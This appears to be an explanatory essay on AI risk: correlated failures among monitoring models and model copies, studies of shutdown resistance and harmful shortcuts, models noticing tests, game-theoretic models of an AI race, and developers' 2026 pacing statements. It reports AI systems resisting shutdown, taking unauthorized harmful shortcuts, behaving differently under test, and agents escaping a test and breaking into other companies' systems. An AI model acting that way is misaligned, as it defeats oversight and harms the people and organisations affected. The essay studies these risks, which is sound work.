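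Two models can also misbehave at different rates but in the same situations. Suppose one model takes a harmful shortcut in 17 of 100 situations, and a second model, meant to stop it, would approve a harmful shortcut in 2 of the same 100. If their failures are independent, both fail in about one situation in 300. If the second model fails only where the first does, both fail in one in 50. The rates in *Instrumental Choices* are good evidence that models differ, but they don't show how well one model could stop another from misbehaving.

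### A million copies of one model

A developer may run a million copies of the same model at once. The copies can act differently, because a model's output is usually partly random and users give the copies different tasks. But they all share whatever traits the model got from training.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates random variation in a model's answers from the error they share by asking models for rough numerical estimates many times. Repeated answers from one model varied independently around that model's average for the question, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. But the average was often wrong, and asking again could not correct it. Copies of a model therefore share the error in its average.

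Suppose there is a 10% chance that training has given a model a dangerous flaw. Each copy of the model has a 1% chance of attempting something harmful in a certain situation if the flaw is present, and no chance if it isn't. Before anyone knows whether the flaw is present, each copy therefore has a 0.1% chance of making the attempt.

- If a million independent agents each had that 0.1% chance, about 1,000 would make the attempt, and the chance that none did would be effectively zero.
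- With a million copies of the model, there is a 90% chance that none makes the attempt and a 10% chance that about 10,000 do.

The expected number of attempts is 1,000 in both cases. Using copies makes it much more likely that there are no attempts, but if there are any, there are ten times as many to deal with at once.

Copies of an AI system are easier to test than independent agents because a laboratory can learn about every copy by testing one. A developer can also correct them all with one update. However, the test must resemble the situations the copies will meet, and a million copies with the same instructions could all react badly to the same unfamiliar input. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this kind of shared failure "monoculture collapse".

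*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which copies of one model traded shares. When the copies had accurate information, they kept prices close to the shares' true value. When they all read the same misleading commentary, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as in a market without AI traders.

For a claim about AI systems in general, then, a thousand runs of one model are closer to one case than to a thousand.

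### Behaviour and motive

A model that interferes with a shutdown may be trying to survive or only to finish its task. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence for self-preservation as weakly positive. One of the two studies behind that rating tested 16 models in a crisis where a harmful act was the only way to preserve their goal, so the models may just have been solving the immediate problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that the evidence from current models would have to be much stronger to support catastrophic conclusions.

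Changing the situation can help show why a model resists shutdown. If it stops resisting once someone else has taken over its task, it probably resisted for the sake of the task. If it still resists when it has no task left to protect, it is more likely to be averse to shutdown itself. If it stops resisting when given a clearer instruction, it may only have misunderstood what people wanted.

A model can also have a low rate of harmful behaviour without often refusing to cause harm. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) found that one model's low rate in a simulated office came mostly from runs in which it never reached a decision. Such runs are unlikely to explain the low rates in *Instrumental Choices*, because the models there finished 98.9% of the jobs in which the approved procedure worked.

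### Models that notice a test

A model that recognizes a test might behave better than usual, or it might treat the situation as fiction and behave worse. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that the model clearly remarked on being tested in only 11 of the 1,680 runs. It took no shortcut in ten of those 11, about what the overall shortcut rate of 5.1% would predict. But a model might notice a test without mentioning it. Järviniemi and colleagues found such remarks more often, especially from the Claude 4.5 models, and warn that this makes their results harder to apply to ordinary use.

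The testers also had to adjust their settings to produce unauthorized behaviour, because the early versions usually produced none. The rates of misbehaviour they found are therefore useful for comparing situations, but not for estimating how often models misbehave in practice. Records of ordinary use would be a good check on the tests. If models misbehaved more in ordinary use than in similar tests, they probably behaved better in the tests because they were being tested. If the rates matched, the test results would be more credible.

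### Whether more capable models will become more alike

Several studies, including Kim and colleagues' work on shared mistakes, suggest that models become more alike as they improve. Ross and colleagues found that more capable models traded more similarly, while sharing a developer made no significant difference. Wang and colleagues found that stronger models tended to choose the same tasks as each other. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that the most capable models cluster around one set of values, while the values of smaller or earlier models vary more.

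Models could become more alike without converging on power-seeking, for example if they all learned to leave shutdown controls alone. Järviniemi and colleagues found no clear trend in how much strategic features affected models' behaviour as capability increased, apart from some evidence that a conflict of goals had a larger effect on more capable models. In *Instrumental Choices*, Gemini 3.1 Pro took shortcuts in 17% of runs while GPT-5.5 took none, so even advanced models from the same period can differ widely.

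None of these tests gave a model a realistic chance of lasting control over people. A model that leaves another team's budget alone might still take something much larger if it had the chance, or might be unable to plan how to get it. Results from later models would support different conclusions.

- If models from many developers took such shortcuts at similar and rising rates, whatever their assigned goals, that would favour convergence on power-seeking.
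- If the rates all fell close to zero, in ordinary use as well as in tests, that would favour convergence on restraint.
- If the rates stayed far apart and changed with each developer's training methods, that would favour lasting differences, and predictions about AI systems in general would be less useful than tests of each new model.

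## Arguments from an AI race

An AI system's behavior depends partly on how carefully people train and test it, and developers who fear being overtaken may take less care. They often defend going fast by saying that stopping would achieve nothing because someone else would build the system anyway.

### One rival is enough

That defence has four premises.

- Somebody could build far more powerful AI soon.
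- If we hold back, at least one rival will build it anyway, and not much later.
- It would be worse for that rival to build it first than for us to.
- Our joining the race would not add enough danger to outweigh the benefit of winning.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find similar premises behind the view that the United States should race China to artificial general intelligence. On this view, the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, adds that an AI that provides this advantage could be possible even if the United States could not build it soon, and that advocates of racing seldom defend the claim that it is possible separately from the claim that the United States could build it soon.

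The argument needs only one capable rival to carry on, though people often overstate its second premise as "everyone is racing". If ten rivals each had an independent 90% chance of holding back, there would be a 65% chance that at least one carried on. Pointing to a developer that has slowed down therefore doesn't refute the argument. A critic has to show that every rival able to build the AI soon would hold back if we did, or that our joining the race would make matters worse.

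A pause follows the weakest-link rule, so it needs nearly every capable developer to hold back. A race among six developers continues if one drops out, whereas a pause among the six may end if one breaks it.

The length of the pause determines which developers count as capable. A developer two years behind the leaders can't overtake them during a three-month pause, so its refusal to join hardly matters. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, accepted a limit of this kind in September 2026. He thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

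The second premise also says that the rival will build the AI whatever we do. Suppose each of five firms would stop if it were sure that the other four would. While they all expect a race, each can truthfully say that the others will build. But none of them is determined to build, and the prediction is true only because they all believe it.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, each developer will build even if the others promise to stop. The outlook is more hopeful if the race is a stag hunt. In that game, two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Each does best by hunting what the other hunts, so it is stable for both to hunt the stag or for both to hunt hares, and both prefer the stag.

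A simple model shows which game two AI developers are playing. Each either builds a very powerful AI or pauses. If neither builds, both get 0. If either builds, there is a probability p of a catastrophe in which each loses D. If there is no catastrophe, whoever finishes first gains W and the other loses L. If both build, the probability of catastrophe is still p, and each is equally likely to finish first.

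If the rival pauses, building is worth (1 − p)W − pD, and pausing is worth 0. Building alone therefore stops paying when

p > W/(W + D)

If the rival builds, both choices carry the same risk of catastrophe, but only building gives a chance to win. Building is better than pausing by (1 − p)(W + L)/2, which is positive unless catastrophe is certain.

So a developer should always build if its rival does. Below the threshold, it should also build if its rival pauses, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma as long as losing is at least as bad as winning is good. Above the threshold, it should pause if its rival pauses, which makes the game a stag hunt.

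If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the probability of catastrophe exceeds 50%. The threshold falls to 10% if the catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Someone who regards human extinction as far worse than victory is good can therefore think catastrophe fairly unlikely and still see the race as a stag hunt.

The model uses each developer's own estimate of p, and those estimates may differ. A developer that puts the risk at 5% expects to gain from building alone when D is nine times W, so it will build whatever the others do. Developers that put the risk at 20% would prefer a pause, but once they expect the first developer to build, they are better off building too. If each of five developers independently has a 90% chance of putting the risk above the threshold, the chance that all five do is 59%.

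### How sure each developer must be

A pause is possible in a stag hunt, but it is not secure. If W = 1, L = 1, D = 9 and p = 20%, a developer faces these payoffs.

| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 0 | −2.6 |
| Developer builds | −1.0 | −1.8 |

Pausing is better than building by 1.0 if the rival pauses, and worse by 0.8 if the rival builds. It is therefore the best reply only if the rival's chance of pausing is above 0.8/1.8, or about 44%.

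With more rivals, the developer has to be at least 44% sure that all of them will pause, if we treat several builders as one. Four independent rivals must each be about 82% likely to pause, because 0.82 multiplied by itself four times is about 0.44. (Counting the builders separately lowers this only to about 80%, since a developer is less likely to win against several of them.)

| Probability of catastrophe | How likely a single rival must be to pause | How likely each of four independent rivals must be to pause |
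|---|---|---|
| 11% | 90% | 97% |
| 15% | 63% | 89% |
| 20% | 44% | 82% |
| 30% | 26% | 71% |
| 50% | 11% | 58% |

A pause is least stable when the risk is just above the level at which developers start to prefer pausing, because their preference is still slight. It becomes more stable as they grow more worried, but even at a 20% risk, with 19 rivals, each would have to be 96% likely to pause for the pause to hold.

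The rivals may not decide independently. If all four would pause because they trusted the same treaty, or would all build because they distrusted it, a pause would be justified if each were 44% likely to pause. A common cause would make a pause much easier to justify, for the same reason that it helps other arguments about nearly all agents.

### What verification changes

If every developer puts the risk above the threshold, none of them wants to break a pause that the others are keeping, so they mainly need to know that the others are keeping it. Suppose a developer thinks each of four independent rivals is 70% likely to pause. The chance that all four will pause is 24%, which is too low. If inspections raised each probability to 95%, the chance would be 81%.

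Inspections also give the other developers time to react. Suppose inspections have a 75% chance of exposing a secret project early enough for a rival to resume work and catch up completely. A developer then loses less by trusting a rival that cheats, and a cheat gains less by starting first. With a single rival, the required confidence in that rival falls from 44% to 11%. With four rivals, the required confidence in each falls from 82% to 58%.

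Inspections alone don't restrain a developer that puts the risk at 5%, because it would gain 0.5 by building alone even if everyone knew it was doing so. Others would have to stop it or punish it. If they took away its AI and imposed a penalty of 1, they would need a better than one-in-three chance of catching it to deter it.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, illustrate how an agreement could change a country's decision to build superintelligence. Suppose the United States thinks that building it carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it doesn't build, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. The United States will build, because 10% is less than 20%. An agreement that brought the chance of China building below 10% would reverse that choice.

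Katzke and Futerman think a state could verify compliance with such an agreement because a superintelligence project would need visible infrastructure and would be distinct from civilian uses of AI. The first point is convincing, since large data centres use a great deal of power and equipment. The second is weaker if commercial firms build the most advanced systems, because inspectors would then have to decide when a new version of a product counted as a forbidden project.

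In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with much the same access as employees. Banks already have supervisors of this kind. The evaluators could notice a broken promise that satellites and electricity bills would not reveal, but they can check only the companies that let them in.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues suggested in 2025 that states might deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could buy time, but only if all the important states believe the threat, because a state that missed or doubted the warning could start a project that others felt obliged to bomb. They also expect algorithms and chips to improve until a dangerous project no longer needs a large data centre, which would make both sabotage and inspection harder.

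### How many teams are racing, and how close they are

If a pause fails, the danger still depends on how the race goes. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. Each of n teams has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much teams mind losing, from 0, where they don't care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster.

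Suppose no team knows any team's skill, including its own. A team that takes slightly fewer precautions is more likely to win, but if it would have won anyway, it has only made its own AI more dangerous. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

The following figures are for full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2, which means skill can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

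| What teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more risk, except when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only unskilled teams cut corners, and they are less likely to win when they have many competitors. Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk. For five teams that don't know anyone's skill, including their own, halving it cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

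The model also implies that a single team can reduce the risk by stopping, contrary to the claim that stopping achieves nothing. If one of those five teams drops out, the risk falls from 60% to 50%. This reduction is much smaller than a pause would achieve, but it doesn't require anyone else to stop.

When all the teams know one another's skill, the leader's precautions depend only on its lead over the second team. With full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% risk of disaster. A larger lead therefore makes the race safer, but a single close rival is enough to make it dangerous even if every other team is far behind.

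In this model, the risk usually rises when teams that are already racing know more about how skilled their rivals are. This seems to count against inspections, but inspectors who reported only whether a forbidden project existed could help to prevent a race without revealing who was ahead. They would probably learn both, so their effect on the risk would depend on what they reported.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams are equally hostile to one another and that each chooses its precautions once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn over time and can wait until they understand a technology better. Whether a close race is more dangerous depends on how hostile the trailing state is and how far behind it is. If it is only moderately hostile, or too far behind to have much hope of winning, it doesn't cut corners, and the danger is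 lower than if it caught up. A very hostile state that is not far behind may cut corners because that is its only chance of winning, so the danger falls if it catches up.

Widening a lead, for example by restricting a rival's access to computer chips, could make a race safer or more dangerous. It is most likely to help if it leaves the rival with no realistic chance of catching up, and most likely to do harm if a hostile rival is still just close enough to catch up.

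Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. If a risky version of a technology becomes somewhat safer, a state that would have waited may decide to use it. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements reduce the danger. In both models, greater enmity never makes the race safer.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the free world's survival would depend on staying ahead of authoritarian states. He expected arms control to be very unstable, because a state that broke an agreement might gain a permanent lead in only a few months.

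In the two-developer model, this means that the payoff for losing is far below −1. The threshold W/(W + D) doesn't contain L, so a worse loss can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But it does raise how confident a developer must be that its rival will pause to justify pausing too. For a developer who puts the risk at 20%, lowering the payoff from −1 to −5 raises the required confidence from 44% to 71%. With four independent rivals, each must be 92% likely to pause. Aschenbrenner's worry is therefore a serious objection to an unverified pause, even for someone who thinks catastrophe fairly likely.

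Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report two further arguments for developing AI quickly, but oppose both. Safe AI could cure diseases and raise incomes, so people would gain by having it earlier. Safety research may also depend on progress in AI, because researchers learn more from advanced systems and could use them as assistants. The second argument supports building such systems eventually, but if safety research takes time, it also supports pausing after each advance.

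*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. That may be right about some military uses of AI, but for superintelligence it assumes that p is small or that losing the race is almost as bad as catastrophe.

### The case against racing

Firms may be racing without good reason, since their speed shows only what they think is in their interest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that states would be wrong to race even if they cared only about themselves. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides get 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They then change this dilemma in two ways.

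- They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because racing raises the risks of losing control of AI, of misuse by the winner and of preventive war.
- They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring domination. A rival could steal the leader's AI models or sabotage its data centres, and a small lead might not be enough.

Racing alone is now no better than mutual restraint. But racing is still better if the rival races, so with these payoffs even a slight doubt that the rival will hold back would make racing the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the payoffs matters, and add that extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory.

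Their argument becomes stronger if joining a race makes catastrophe more likely. The two-developer model assumed a 20% risk whether one developer builds or both do. With the same payoffs, if a second builder raises the risk above about 29%, pausing is better even when the rival is certain to build. Whether racing adds that much danger is therefore one of the most important questions in the dispute. Racing might add little danger if the rival was already reckless, but a lot if each developer would have been careful without a close competitor.

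Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think no rival is certain to do so. They argue that holding back makes a rival less likely to race, whereas racing can persuade the rival that it has no choice but to race too. In 2025 they thought that the United States and China were not yet in such a race, partly because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and firms were still giving many models away. China's intentions matter more to this question than American speeches do, but there is little evidence about those intentions.

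Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. If superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence, China would have reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. The United States could avoid this danger only if China didn't understand the stakes, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could win. But if China didn't understand the stakes, the United States would have no reason to race. So large a project is unlikely to stay secret, and if China thought it could win, the race would be close and leave no time for safety. Losing control of an AI that could defeat any army would also be disastrous, and whoever did control it could overthrow democracy at home.

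They conclude that the game is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Under payoffs that fit their description, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it alone races, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. The state should hold back if it is more than about 11% sure that the other will. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that the required confidence can be low when both sides value restraint highly.

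This argument applies only to people who expect a decisive advantage. Someone who expects AI to give a large but ordinary advantage has less reason to fear a preventive war, but also less reason to accept a serious risk to be first.

Arbel and Tokson think the advantage would be of this ordinary kind. They see no finish line in AI and argue that a leader's progress helps its rivals. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese firm DeepSeek released its own only four months later. If discoveries spread that fast, a state gains little lasting benefit from racing. But a pause would also be harder to maintain, because a holdout could build on whatever the leaders had already published.

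The case against racing is strongest for two states that both fear catastrophe and weaker for firms. A firm can profit from being first without dominating anyone, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the firm. A firm that ignored that harm might see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, while a government would see it as a stag hunt.

### Why most states never built a nuclear bomb

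In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Four had them at the time, and nine have them today. Many other states have had the money and expertise to build a bomb.

They abstained for different reasons. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection. South Korea and Taiwan gave up weapons programmes under American pressure. Sweden dropped its programme partly because of cost and public opposition. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, international inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons are not secretly making them, so a government that abstains can be more confident that its neighbours are abstaining too.

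This record is good evidence against the claim that everyone who can build a dangerous technology will build it. It also shows that states can show restraint without sharing a motive. But although more than 95% of the world's states have no nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union still built tens of thousands, so an argument that depends on only one rival going ahead would have been correct about nuclear weapons.

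An agreement can survive a few holdouts if they don't threaten to overtake the others. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. France and China refused to join, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty held, probably because neither country could catch up with the superpowers through these tests. A limited agreement on AI might likewise survive a developer's refusal to join if that developer was far behind, but probably not if it was only a few months behind.

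Restraint may be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI is profitable and a finished model is easy to copy. But the small number of suppliers of the machines that print the most advanced chips may make restraint easier. These suppliers could limit who can build the largest AI systems, much as the difficulty of making plutonium limits who can build a bomb. Arbel and Tokson note that leads in making these machines have lasted for decades.

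### What AI developers said in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers included senior executives, and Willison (2026) put their number at 1,324 a few days later. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (The Decoder) notes that they did not ask for a pause. They argued that no company or country could slow down alone. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

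In a September statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on developers to agree at once on a common framework for pacing their work, without waiting for the federal government to act.

Later that month, Amodei called for slower progress in three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators, firms in democratic countries would agree on common limits, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Within nine hours, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had expressed support.

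In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a possible US law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside companies. According to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), the law would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and Amodei suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. He still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

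VandeHei and Allen report that in the same week, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that OpenAI and its rivals accept shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. They also report that Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep AI under human control, and that Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was no way forward without regulation.

The main opposition came from people close to the US government. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan an attempt to impose costs that large companies could afford and small ones could not. President Trump warned that tighter safety rules could help China win, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026).

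We can't tell from these statements which game the developers are playing. In both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, players prefer joint restraint to a race, so a developer in either game has reason to ask for a law that binds everyone. A leading firm might also want such a law to hold back its competitors. Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made the September proposal.

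### What they did

Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than statements. After the September proposal, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei called this a substantial delay because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using its most advanced new models for research into more capable ones.

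Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test in July and broke into at least two other companies' systems. Altman said this forced OpenAI to pause training for a time that summer.

So not every developer always goes as fast as it can. These delays were short, though, and each firm chose its own. Amodei wants the law to require a wait four to six times as long as the one Anthropic adopted alone. We would expect this of a firm that would hold back further if its rivals had to as well, but a firm that wanted credit for caution without slowing down much might do the same.

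The delays also do little to refute the claim that someone else will build more powerful AI. Eleven weeks after the September proposal, VandeHei and Allen found that models were still becoming more powerful and that there were no new laws and no real enforcement, although the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic itself speeds up the race. It tries to lead the field so that others copy its safety practices, but its lead also gives them a reason to go faster. Amodei acknowledges this tension and thinks that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

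A long pause would need both the United States and China, since developers in either country could carry on if the other stopped. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomes, but a hotline doesn't limit what either country builds. When the American companies called for a slower pace in September, Berkowitz saw no similar change of mind in China.
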